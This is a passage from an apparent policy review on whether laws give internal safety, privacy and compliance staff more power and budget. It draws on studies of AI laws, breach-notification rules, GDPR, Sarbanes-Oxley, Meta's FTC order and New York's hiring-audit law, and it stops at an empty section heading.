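These conditions could help or hurt an engineer who wants two more weeks of testing. The law now clearly covers testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, so the legal department has a reason to listen. But if the model has passed every test in the company's safety framework, a lawyer may honestly answer that the law doesn't require another one. A product lead could then use that answer to refuse, and the engineer might be worse off than before asking.

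### Rules that companies expect

The review by Deng and colleagues supports the idea that regulation helps advocates, and covers a wider range of companies. They cite six studies in which researchers identified existing or expected rules as a way to secure investment in responsible AI. Practitioners told their leaders that the company would need this work to operate in regulated markets, an argument leaders could accept even if they disagreed with the ethical one.

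The argument worked particularly well at companies with established legal and compliance teams, which already devote attention and money to legal risks. An advocate at a bank, for example, can use a process that has existed for decades. A young AI company may have only one lawyer, and the advocate may first have to explain to that lawyer what the model does.

Deng and colleagues also found that companies often act before a regulator can punish them. The prospect of scrutiny led them to write internal policies, create specialised jobs and assign resources to responsible AI. This makes sense because companies need time to hire and train a testing team before a law takes effect. A bill may therefore strengthen an advocate's case before it passes, and the case may weaken again if legislators drop the bill.

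Practitioners' priorities seem to follow the law as well. In four surveys, practitioners consistently ranked privacy above other concerns such as fairness, transparency and safety. The reviewers link this to privacy regulation. European practitioners often said they had learned about responsible AI through the GDPR. But Australian practitioners also became more aware of the subject through their government's voluntary AI ethics principles. Governments can evidently raise awareness without a mandate, although awareness alone does not give teams a budget for testing.

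The evidence least favorable to the idea that regulation moves budgets comes from finance, recruitment and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws have applied for years. Deng and colleagues cite three studies of companies in these fields. Advocates at these companies could point to a legal duty, and fairness testing was often a formal requirement, but the companies rarely gave staff systematic support or assigned people with the skills to do the testing.

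Interviews also make it difficult to isolate the effect of regulation. In one of the reviewed studies, German practitioners traced their formal requirements for explaining their models' decisions to the law, but also to clients, the company's risk management and its own ethics policies. If a law and a large customer require the same thing, an employee may reasonably mention both, and a researcher can't tell which would have been enough on its own.

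### Early responses to the AI Act

*From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 people about the AI Act. Four said their organisations systematically followed developments, and six said theirs were trying out ways to comply or adapting their processes. Only one organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements and was monitoring them.

Seven of the 15 said this compliance work took less than ten hours a month, about 6% of a full-time job. None of the organisations had yet built automatic compliance checks into their software release process, where a failed check could stop a launch. The respondents still worried about breaking the law. Twelve mentioned legal risks, ten mentioned harm to their reputation, and eight mentioned losing contracts or other business. They expected to do much more compliance work once the whole Act applied.

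Fifteen people are too few to represent an industry, but their answers show that an organisation can take a legal risk seriously and still spend very little on it. An advocate who warns that a law is coming may get a sympathetic hearing but only ten hours a month for the work.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied from the inside how one AI start-up turned the Act's requirements into work for its team. They extracted requirements from the legal text, then asked the company's experts to assess them and suggest ways to meet them. The staff then decided together what to do first.

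The researchers found that this made governance work, which had been easy to overlook, visible and shared. That could matter a good deal to an internal advocate who works alone, as many of the volunteers in 2019 did. If colleagues have ranked a safety task near the top of a shared list, a manager will have a harder time treating it as one employee's hobby.

Researchers read the law and organised the discussions for this start-up, work that most companies would have to pay for. Asking staff to rank tasks doesn't oblige anyone to fund them. The study shows one way to involve engineers in compliance, but not how many companies would do this on their own.

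### What changed at the frontier developers

More than a year before California passed its law, frontier developers promised in Seoul to publish safety protocols. A safety framework that a company published in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the law created the company's safety process, although the law may have made the company keep that process.

The difference is easier to see at OpenAI because it has published rules from both periods. Compared with the *Preparedness Framework*, the later *Frontier Governance Framework* gave lawyers and compliance staff a recognised role in maintaining the company's rules and made the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing risks.

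The new laws probably caused at least the last of these changes, since OpenAI would have had little reason to involve its Irish board without a European rule. But the chief executive kept the right to make the decision that matters most to the engineer.

The largest reported transfer of staff, at Anthropic in late 2026, was voluntary, according to Amodei, who was still asking for laws that would bind competitors too. If he expected such laws to pass, the prospect of regulation may have made the decision easier.

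OpenAI's safety committee got its power to stop a release from state supervision of charities, not from AI laws.

Researchers measuring how the new laws affect budgets will have to account for companies that acted early. Suppose a developer had 20 people testing for severe risks in 2023, hired 20 more in 2024 because it expected a law, and had 42 a year after the law took effect. Researchers who used the staff count from just before the law took effect as their baseline would attribute two added staff to the law. If they used the 2023 count instead, they would attribute 22, including anyone the company hired because customers asked for more testing or because the whole business was growing.

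Comparing different kinds of safety work inside the same company would help separate the law's effect from general growth, which should affect all of them. But the comparison could exaggerate the benefit if the company moves people between teams. Suppose 20 people work on risks that the law covers and 20 on harms that it doesn't. After the law takes effect, the company hires five people for the first team and transfers five more from the second. The teams now have 30 and 15 people, a gap of 15, but the company has added only five safety staff.

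There are too few companies to test the effect of California's law by comparing developers just below its $500 million revenue threshold, which escape the heaviest duties, with those just above it. Europe's reports on each model should eventually let officials track the resources of internal testing teams from one model to the next, but officials would still need to ask companies for figures from before they had to report.

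## Who gained power when privacy, security and finance were regulated?

Governments have regulated data security, privacy and finance for decades, so these fields have a longer record than AI. Each has people in much the same position as the safety engineer.

The experience of privacy, security and finance is only a partial guide to AI safety. A security chief who wants to protect laptops can buy a product that works, but much of what an AI safety team wants to do is research that may fail.

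### Security chiefs and the encryption rule

*The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) draws on two-hour interviews with nine chief information security officers, the executives responsible for protecting an organisation's data. The interviews took place in 2008 and 2009 at large organisations, including a telecommunications company, a health insurer and a research university.

State breach-notification laws made American organisations tell people when an outsider got hold of their personal data. Federal rules for health care and finance were management-based, leaving each organisation to write its own security plan.

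The breach laws exempted encrypted data, so encryption became the obvious way to avoid an embarrassing announcement. In practice the laws worked like directive regulation, even though they didn't order anyone to encrypt data. One health care organisation encrypted 40,000 laptops in a very short time. Five of the nine security chiefs described these laws as a major influence without being asked about them.

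Security staff lost some of their say over spending as data breach laws spread. One health care security chief had been building up the tools and skills to resist increasingly sophisticated network attacks. After the laws spread, the investment went to encryption instead, with little thought about whether anyone used the data. Thaw compares this to a bank locking its vault but leaving the back window open. Senior managers also relied less on the security chief's judgement, because anyone can check whether a laptop is encrypted.

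The federal rules made organisations rely more on their technical staff. Few senior managers could judge whether a security plan was sensible, so they had to ask somebody who could. The security chiefs in finance and health care liked these rules, but they had helped to write them and had an interest in rules that made their advice necessary.

Being asked for advice did not get security chiefs the money to act on it. The rules required "reasonable" security without defining it. Suppose a security chief asks for $2 million to monitor the network for intruders, and the finance chief asks whether the law requires it. The security chief can only truthfully answer "possibly". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, had mostly acted against companies with glaring failures, so the finance chief could reply that the FTC had never punished a company whose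 security was as good as theirs.

A specific case was more useful to security staff than the general standard. One security chief thought it would have been hard to defend certain practices inside the company without the FTC's action against TJX, the retailer behind T.J. Maxx. Thaw suggests that regulators refer to technical standards that an expert body keeps up to date, which would give security chiefs something definite to cite without writing a particular technology into law. The European code of practice for AI, which calls for "appropriate" resources, could likewise leave the head of a safety team with nothing definite to cite.

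### What the breach figures can't settle

Thaw also tried to measure which rules prevented more breaches. He used 2,107 reports of breaches at American organisations between 2000 and 2010, from a public database that relied mainly on news stories and requests for official records. Of these, 810 came from health care and finance, where federal rules already applied when the breach laws took effect. The other 1,297 came from organisations that had not faced such rules before.

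Reports rose as the breach laws spread, then began to fall around the summer of 2008. Thaw assumes that by then every organisation knew it had to report, so a fall should mean better security. He fitted a straight line to each group's reports from that point.

| | Health care and finance | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that applied | Federal rules and breach laws | Breach laws |
| Change in reports from one period to the next | −0.150 | −0.588 |
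| Probability of so strong a trend by chance alone | 12% | About 0.002% |

Breach reports fell almost four times as fast among organizations covered only by breach laws as among those also covered by federal rules. Thaw nevertheless concludes that combining the two works best, and may be up to four times more effective than breach laws alone. He reasons that banks and hospitals had already improved their security under the federal rules, so they had less room to improve.

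The figures don't establish that, though it could be true. The fall in health care and finance was not statistically significant, so there may have been no real fall. Banks and hospitals might also have improved slowly because the breach laws affected them less, or because criminals attacked them more. And if their reports had fallen faster than everyone else's, people could just as easily have taken that as proof that two kinds of rule are better than one.

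Comparing the slopes also exaggerates the gap between the groups, because one group started with more reports. Thaw's figures fit calendar months counted from January 2000. If he counted that way, his line for the other organisations falls from about 27 reports a month to 10, a drop of 63%, and his line for health care and finance falls from about 14 to 10, a drop of 28%. Relative to their starting level, the other organisations then improved a little over twice as fast.

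The exemption for encrypted data also makes a fall in reports hard to interpret. A company that lost a laptop every month in both 2007 and 2010 would have stopped reporting the losses once it encrypted the data. Its customers would have been safer, because a thief couldn't read the files, but the fall in reports wouldn't show whether the company had become any better at keeping hackers out of its network.

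### Privacy officers in four countries

Bamberger and Mulligan (2013), in *Privacy in Europe*, judged vague rules much more favourably. They compared leading companies in the United States, Germany, France and Spain by interviewing privacy officers between 2008 and 2012. The three European countries had put the same EU privacy directive into national law, but in quite different ways.

American privacy law was a patchwork, and the FTC relied on a broad ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A study of seven American companies in 1994 found that executives neglected privacy and left it to mid-level managers, one of whom said "we just try something." Later interviews found that the leading companies had put privacy officers into senior management. One of them directed 20 people who worked only on privacy and another 300 in the business units.

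The officers thought the vagueness of American law had helped them. Their superiors didn't know what a good privacy programme looked like, so they let the officers decide. One officer's bosses asked for a wonderful programme and wanted the officer to tell them what that meant. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, their earlier study of American companies, Bamberger and Mulligan also credited privacy campaigners, the press and the growth of a privacy profession.

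German law was more detailed, but companies still had to work out how to apply it, and regulators mostly gave advice. The law required companies above a certain size to appoint a data protection officer and protected that officer's independence. The officers were allied with works councils, which represent employees and had to approve any use of data that affected staff. When managers wouldn't listen, one officer took them to see the regulator.

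Another German officer found that a protected position was not enough. This officer, alone in an office at headquarters, wrote fifteen guidelines and policies in one day. They had "absolutely no effect" because there was nobody in the business units to put them into practice.

French and Spanish companies faced more formalities, such as registering their databases with the regulator and documenting people's consent. Much of the expertise stayed with the regulator. Spanish companies typically left privacy to a central legal team, while arrangements at French companies varied a good deal. Privacy staff had little influence over product design in either country. Some of them said full compliance was impossible, whereas the German officers were confident that they complied. A French officer who had worked in the other countries thought the Germans took compliance to mean having a good process,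 while the others took it to mean getting every result right.

Bamberger and Mulligan chose to interview privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, mostly at large companies. The officers were describing their own importance, and Bamberger and Mulligan did not measure how well any company protected privacy. The legal scholar Ari Waldman has argued that privacy offices can still approve intrusive products, and this could be true even of an officer with 300 helpers.

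A company can strengthen its privacy staff without a new law. In an interview with the law professor Daniel Solove, Bamberger and Mulligan describe how Yahoo gave the Chinese government information in 2004 that led to the imprisonment of the journalist Shi Tao. After a furious congressional hearing and several lawsuits, Yahoo gave its privacy staff more power and resources. It later fought the National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. The two cases involved different governments, so the stronger privacy staff may not fully explain why Yahoo resisted the second time, but American privacy law had not changed between them.

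### Why vague rules helped some officers more than others

In both sets of findings, vague rules made executives depend on specialists to interpret them. Thaw's security chiefs then had trouble turning their interpretation into a budget. They also needed costly equipment, while a privacy officer can do a lot with staff and access to meetings. An AI safety team is more like the security chiefs in this respect, because it needs computing power. A vague AI law might therefore get the head of safety into launch meetings without getting the team more computing power.

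Something similar explains the disagreement about breach laws. Bamberger and Mulligan's American officers said these laws had made boards pay attention and brought more resources to privacy. Thaw's security chiefs said the laws had diverted money from other threats. Both groups can be right about the same company. If a breach law raises a $10 million security budget to $12 million but $7 million of it has to go to encryption, the company spends more on security, but the security chief has only $5 million for everything else.

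Vague rules also seem to give experts power only when companies face outside pressure. American companies worried about the FTC, campaigners and the press, and German companies had to deal with works councils. If nobody is likely to object, an executive has little reason to ask an expert what "reasonable" means.

Germany's law left companies some room to decide how to protect data, but it required them to appoint a data protection officer and protected that officer's job. A legislature can treat other risks the same way, letting specialists choose the tests while specifying who they report to and who can dismiss them.

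These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Four countries are too few to separate the effect of the rules' wording from the effects of other differences between Germany and Spain. The two projects also weren't independent, since Mulligan advised Thaw on his doctoral research and Thaw helped with her research.

### Authority written into law

The GDPR has applied across the European Union since 2018 and gives data protection officers a position much like the one they had in Germany. Not every company has to have an officer. *Article 38 Position of the data protection officer* requires those that do to provide the resources the officer needs. The company can't tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. It also has to involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner" in all data protection issues, which should rule out waiting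 until the day before launch to ask for an opinion.

The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. This wording came from the governments' draft of June 2015 and gave the officer a stronger position than earlier versions did, according to *Determining the reporting line of the DPO* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

But the data protection officer can only monitor and advise, not issue instructions, according to Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)*, a German lawyer's guide. An officer who thinks a product is unlawful can tell the chief executive so without being fired for it, and the chief executive can launch the product anyway. The law makes it safer to object, which would be valuable to many internal advocates, but it doesn't give the officer any power over the decision.

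The EU's Digital Services Act, which Peers (2026) summarises, has special rules for the largest online platforms and search engines. These companies must set up a compliance function that is independent of their operations and has "sufficient authority, stature and resources" and access to the company's management body (Prighter, *Article 41 Compliance function*). The head of the function reports directly to management, including about failures to comply (*DSA Recital 99*). The company can remove that person only if the management body approves. The EU's Digital Markets Act has a nearly identical clause (Prighter, *Article 28 Compliance function*).

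This is more ambitious than anything in the American state AI laws. Its weak point is the word "sufficient", because a compliance chief who wants ten more staff has to persuade the management body that the current number is too low, and may have no better evidence than Thaw's security chiefs had.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, makes a listed company's chief executive and finance chief personally accountable for its financial reports. With every annual and quarterly report, both must certify that, as far as they know, the report is not misleading, and that they have evaluated the company's controls over its accounts. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully.

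Executives who have to certify financial reports don't want surprises, so many first ask the managers below them to sign internal certifications. An accountant who wants another week to check a figure can then go to a manager who has a personal reason to agree. It is less clear how much executives fear the penalty in practice. In 2005 a jury acquitted HealthSouth's Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule.

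The act also gave independent directors control of a budget decision, which is a rarer change. Managers had often chosen the firm that would check their work. Under the act, independent directors on the audit committee hire and pay the outside auditor, and the company must provide whatever funding the committee considers appropriate for this. An equivalent rule for an AI developer would let independent directors commission outside tests of a model and require the company to pay for them.

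| Law | Who gains a position | Who decides how much money they get | Can they block a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data protection officer | The company, which must provide what the job requires | No |
| Digital Services Act | Compliance function | The company, which must provide "sufficient" resources | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Audit committee | The committee itself, for auditors and advisers | It can replace the auditor, and executives can refuse to certify a report |

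A good deal of the new compliance spending went to accountants. In 2005, Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement that they assess their financial controls and have them audited. The companies spent an average of $4.36 million on this in the first year, including about $1.3 million paid to their auditors. Most of them were large, and critics complained that the same work was a much greater burden for small companies.

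### Bank risk officers before the financial crisis

A title and a reporting line don't guarantee influence. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) examined whether risk managers' influence made a difference at large American banking groups between 1995 and 2010. The study scored that influence by whether each group had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer and one of the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The score also covered the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its independent members had banking experience.

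Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis were less exposed to extreme losses during it, and had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better shareholder returns. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was followed by lower exposure to extreme losses and higher profits in the next.

A chief risk officer's pay is a better sign of influence than the title, because a bank can give anyone the title but will seldom pay someone nearly as much as the chief executive and then ignore them. Researchers could apply the same test to frontier AI developers by checking whether the head of safety is an executive officer and how that person's pay compares with the head of research's.

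The main difficulty is that cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to allow for this, but nobody assigned risk officers at random. Most of these banks had chosen their own arrangements, and the Federal Reserve began to require chief risk officers at the largest ones only after the crisis. The study is therefore better evidence for having a powerful risk officer than for making a reluctant bank appoint one, since that bank could choose somebody who never objects.

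### Facebook's privacy order

Facebook, now Meta, was a reluctant company in that sense. In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against it for violating a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their data. A new 20-year order changed who had authority over privacy inside the company.

Facebook's board had to create an independent privacy committee, and the company had to appoint compliance officers whom only that committee, not chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, could remove. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers had to certify every quarter that the company was following the order, and could face personal penalties for a false statement. The company also had to review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launch and record the result, and an outside assessor would check the whole programme.

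A launch now had to wait for the review. For someone worried about a product, this was much better than the situation responsible AI staff described to Ali and colleagues, in which product teams often consulted them too late. But two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. One, Rohit Chopra, objected that it let Facebook decide how much privacy its users should have and did not change the financial incentives behind its use of their data.

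The order seems to have directed a lot of money to privacy. Meta said in early 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, well above the penalty. It also said its product, engineering and operations staff working mainly on privacy had grown from a few hundred to more than 3,000. These are the company's own figures, and some of the growth would have happened anyway because of the GDPR and other laws. Even so, this case comes closest in this field to showing that a regulator's order increased staff and budget at a large technology company.

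Meta had added staff, but in May 2023 the FTC accused it of failing to comply fully with the order, citing gaps that the outside assessor had found. Meta disputed the accusation and went to court.

The human reviewers then began to lose power. In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, including those for privacy. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Human review would no longer be the default. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated issues. In October 2025 it laid off staff in its risk organisation, saying that automation had reduced the number of roles it needed.

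Automation may have improved some reviews. Software applies the same rules to every product, and reviewers who no longer have to approve a change of button colour have more time to examine a new way of tracking people. But a human reviewer can also notice a danger that isn't on the questionnaire and keep objecting to it. The order required the company to review its products but left it considerable freedom over how. If a law requires AI developers to assess models before release, they could likewise automate the assessments, especially as AI systems become able to do more of the work.

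### Surgeons and the 80-hour week

Staff can also differ in how well they use a rule. In 2003 the body that accredits American medical training limited trainee doctors to working 80 hours a week. Surgical trainees had often worked far longer, and many senior surgeons thought that a good surgeon never handed over a patient at the end of the day.

For *Operating Room* (2009), Katherine Kellogg, a management researcher at MIT, spent 15 months observing how similar surgical departments at two hospitals responded to the same rule. To keep within 80 hours, the most junior trainees had to hand their remaining work to a colleague on the night shift. Both hospitals had people at several levels who wanted the handoffs to work and others who wanted to keep the old system, but only one hospital changed what its surgeons did.

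At that hospital, the reformers regularly met away from the defenders of the old system. The meetings included people from every rank whose work would have to change, so a junior trainee could find out that a more senior one would support a handover, and they could agree on who would do what. Reformers at the other hospital had no chance to meet this way. A trainee who tried to hand over work faced the objections more or less alone, and the old practice survived.

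Organising was not always enough. At one hospital described in Kellogg's *Making the Cut* (2012), reformers came together, but defenders of the old system used differences in status to divide them, and the change failed. Kellogg studied very few hospitals, and they may have differed in ways that an observer would miss. But she watched what people did over many months, whereas most studies of responsible AI rely on interviews.

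The comparison matters for AI developers because a single law, such as California's, covers companies that are organized quite differently. An engineer who wants two more weeks of testing would be more likely to get them at a company where testers, product engineers and lawyers regularly talk without the people responsible for the launch. The same law might change very little at a company where each of them argues with the product lead separately.

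## When does compliance produce paperwork instead of safety?

Anyone could check whether a trainee surgeon had worked more than 80 hours. Most duties in the AI laws are vaguer, and a company can meet them through symbolic compliance, which means adopting offices, documents or reviews that formally satisfy a law without changing what product teams do or the level of risk. This can result from a series of reasonable decisions, without anyone intending it.

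### How a complaints procedure became a legal defence

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described the process in *Working Law* (2016), a book about job discrimination in the United States. She wanted to know why so much inequality at work remained fifty years after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act. Waldman (2020) explains her account in *Privacy Law's False Promise* and applies it to technology firms.

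The process begins with a law that bans discrimination without defining it. Personnel managers and company lawyers have to decide what the law requires, and since their job is to protect the company, they focus on avoiding lawsuits. They write a policy, appoint a diversity officer and set up a complaints procedure. They describe these arrangements to their counterparts at other companies, who copy them.

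An employee who thinks she lost a promotion because of her sex now takes her complaint to the diversity officer, who works for the company. In-house lawyers and managers decide what the law means in her case. If she sues, the company's lawyers tell the judge about the procedure. Edelman found that judges at first only mentioned such procedures, later treated them as evidence that the company had not discriminated, and in some cases eventually accepted their existence as sufficient evidence. In 1998 the Supreme Court let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they took reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the company's procedures.

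By this stage, courts judge companies by a test that companies largely wrote themselves. A company can pass it with a diversity officer who has no power, or with an internal panel that rejects every claim.

Something similar could happen at an AI developer. Suppose a law calls for "appropriate" testing, and the company's lawyers respond by setting up a review board. When an engineer asks for two more weeks of testing, the product lead refers the request to the board, which meets once a month and has never delayed a launch. When a regulator asks about testing, the company hands over the board's minutes.

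Officials could accept formal structures as evidence of compliance sooner for AI than they did for discrimination. The European code of practice already presumes that a large company has allocated responsibility for risk properly if it assigns roughly the four roles the code describes. An official could accept the organisation chart without asking whether the risk officer on it has ever changed a launch. The presumption covers only the assignment of roles, so the company must still meet the code's other duties.

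Edelman's account explains how a law can fail, but it doesn't show that laws usually do. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a reply to her book, argues that putting managers in charge of compliance is not always harmful. Another reply, *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), examines when symbolic structures might be effective. Edelman herself accepted that a policy against discrimination can be a first step if the company enforces it.

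### Privacy rules that shrink to fit the product

Waldman spent several years interviewing privacy staff, lawyers and engineers, attending industry conferences and reading trade journals. He concluded that privacy law was following the same pattern.

Privacy law was also vague. The GDPR requires companies to protect privacy "by design", but Waldman found no official guidance that explained what an engineer had to do. The FTC expected companies to give consumers "adequate" notice of how they used data, but never defined "adequate".

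Lawyers and privacy staff can narrow such a duty by changing whose risk they measure. The GDPR addresses risks to the people whose data a company holds. A deputy general counsel told Waldman that many of the programmes he had seen dealt more with risks to the organisation, such as a fine, a lawsuit or having to testify before Congress. For example, an app might store location data that could help a violent former partner find a user. If a regulator is unlikely to notice, the company faces little risk even though the risk to the user is high.

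Engineers can narrow the duty again when they build the product. Many of the engineers Waldman interviewed thought privacy meant giving users choices, and they often put speed and efficiency first. An engineer who thinks this way can add a setting that hardly anyone changes and leave the app collecting as much data as before. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". A former engineer at Google and Microsoft said nobody wanted to stop creativity.

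Outside assessments can also become paperwork. A 2011 settlement with the FTC required Google to have an independent assessor examine its privacy programme. Waldman read a redacted version of the first report and found that the assessor relied almost entirely on Google's own statements. In one place the report repeated the wording of the FTC's order and cited Google's answers as evidence. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could make the same mistake if they accept a developer's description of its tests without watching any.

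Waldman's interviews are good evidence that compliance can turn into paperwork, but they don't show how often it does. Only three interviewees said that privacy teams didn't want to get in the way, and he did not measure whether products became more intrusive. The leading privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed saw the law as a minimum and tried to do more. Waldman also acknowledges that many privacy staff work hard for users, and that a possible fine of 4% of worldwide revenue helps them get executives to listen.

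Other privacy specialists are less pessimistic. Daniel Solove wrote on TeachPrivacy that many privacy programmes are generally a good thing, although Waldman's criticisms needed an answer. In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), another critic calls the claim that privacy assessments aren't working "a false conclusion".

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to hire an independent auditor every year to check for race and gender bias in any automated tools they rely on to screen job applicants. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool. No government had previously required bias audits of commercial software.

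Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for employers' audits and notices in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Across 391 employers, they and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

The researchers warn against concluding that more than 370 employers broke the law. Some employers may not have used such a tool, or may have emailed their notices to applicants. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover them. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and only one would need an audit, but an outsider couldn't tell which because they can't see how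 much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

Wright and colleagues call the absence of a published audit "null compliance", because it doesn't show whether an employer broke the law. An employer may never have heard of the law, or may have paid for an audit and decided not to publish it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits. They tried to find every audit, while Wright and colleagues searched a sample of employers, so the larger number doesn't show that compliance improved.

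Employers probably publish good audit results and keep bad ones to themselves. An audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves a closer look. Only nine of the 386 published ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

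The law did affect some employers. One told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen not to use its hiring tools for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported similar caution among other employers. Avoiding these tools protects applicants from any bias in them, but human recruiters may be just as biased, and no law makes employers publish an audit of their recruiters.

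Poor enforcement made matters worse. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a review by New York State's comptroller. The city agency in charge of enforcement had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same 32. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the agency. The agency also didn't use its workbook for judging violations or ask the city's technology office for help, though it could have done both.

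Stronger enforcement may soon give the same law a fairer test. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has a more aggressive commissioner, a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its early priorities. If many more employers publish audits while the law's wording stays the same, weak enforcement was probably a large part of the problem.

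### Security spending by choice and under pressure

Money that a company spends because of a law may do less good than money it chooses to spend. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, studied how long American health care organisations went before a security failure. Those that invested before a failure had fewer failures than those that invested afterwards, and got more for their money. But early investment did less good when the organisation made it under outside pressure, including from regulators.

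One explanation is that a hospital's security staff know where its weaknesses are. If they choose the project, they can fix the worst weakness, but under a mandate they may have to start with whatever the regulator will check. This fits what Thaw's security chiefs said about encryption. But hospitals that invest without pressure may also have better managers, who would get more out of any project.

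A mandate can be worthwhile even if it makes spending less effective. Suppose that $1 million of voluntary spending prevents four breaches and $1 million of required spending prevents two. If a law makes ten hospitals spend $1 million each when they would otherwise have spent nothing, it prevents 20 breaches. The law does net harm only if it replaces enough voluntary spending to outweigh that gain. If six other hospitals were already spending $1 million each voluntarily and now spend it all on what the regulator checks, they prevent 12 fewer breaches than before, and the law still prevents eight overall.

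Frontier developers look more like the six hospitals than the ten, because they were testing for severe risks before any law required it. A mandate that specified exactly which tests to run could do more harm than one that left the choice to their testers.

### What safety staff may lose

Staff who have to write reports have less time for testing, which is one way a company ends up with the "minimum viable ethics" that Ahlawat and colleagues described. But the small survey on the EU's AI Act found that some organisations spent little time on compliance. No frontier developer has published figures on how its safety staff spend their time, so we don't know how much testing time they lose to reporting. The amount probably depends on whether the company hires people to write the reports or gives the job to its testers.

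Software can reduce the time compliance takes. When Waldman did his research, companies could already buy templates and automated privacy programmes. But software can miss a gap that a person would notice, as with Meta's automated reviews. Deng and colleagues recommend rules that put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance.

A legal minimum can also become the most that a company does. Waldman compares compliance programmes built around the company's own risk to "teaching to the test", the same problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed. Suppose one developer runs 10 tests on each model, another runs 50, and a new law requires 30. The first has to add 20 tests, but if the second drops 20, the total stays the same. None of these studies tracked whether companies that already exceeded a law's requirements did less after it took effect, so it is unclear whether developers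 would cut back like this.

There is better evidence that legal risk can discourage companies from writing down bad news, or at least from disclosing it. Wright and colleagues calculated that an employer that published nothing would face a penalty of at most $547,500 a year under New York City's law. A published audit showing bias could help applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. A lawyer might therefore advise the employer to break the publication rule. The researchers inferred this from the incentives and from what auditors said, but had no account from a lawyer who had given such advice.

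Lawyers can also keep a finding confidential by commissioning the work themselves. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a "privileged review" of their existing bias audits, to find and fix any gaps. Legal privilege generally lets a client keep confidential exchanges with a lawyer out of court, so an engineer may tell a lawyer what they would never put in an email to the product lead. But if the lawyer restricts who can read the engineer's warning, the regulator and the team that could fix the problem may never see it.

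Written records give a product lead a reason to listen to an engineer, but they can also lead the legal department to ask the engineer not to write anything down.

### Making someone responsible for the result

Employment law also provides some of the best evidence that offices and procedures can work. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combined a survey of 708 private American workplaces with the figures they reported to the government between 1971 and 2002. The combined data showed when each workplace started a diversity programme and whether the share of women and Black people among its managers then changed.

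Diversity training for managers did little to diversify management, and the odds that a Black woman was a manager fell by about 7% after a workplace introduced it. Workplaces did better when they made somebody responsible for progress, by writing a plan with goals, appointing full-time diversity staff or setting up a committee with members from across the company. After a workplace set up a committee, the odds of being a manager rose by about 19% for white women, 27% for Black women and 12% for Black men. Training and mentoring also worked better where somebody was responsible for progress.

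These results complicate Edelman's account, because a diversity office was one of her examples of an empty symbol. Such offices seem to have been effective when their staff had to answer for numbers that they and their superiors could see. The law may have helped too. Employers subject to federal affirmative action rules usually had to make a manager responsible for compliance, and some programmes worked better at those employers.

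The researchers compared each workplace with itself over time, so permanent differences between good and bad employers can't explain the results. Changes within a workplace still could. For example, a new chief executive might have set up a committee and also started promoting more women for other reasons. The gains were also modest. If 10 of every 100 Black women at a workplace were managers, a 27% rise in the odds would bring that to about 12.

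This evidence favours making an AI developer's head of safety responsible for something measurable. A course on responsible AI for product managers would probably do less. Choosing what to measure is harder for safety, because a company can count the women it promotes but not the disasters it prevented.

### Inspectors and self-regulation

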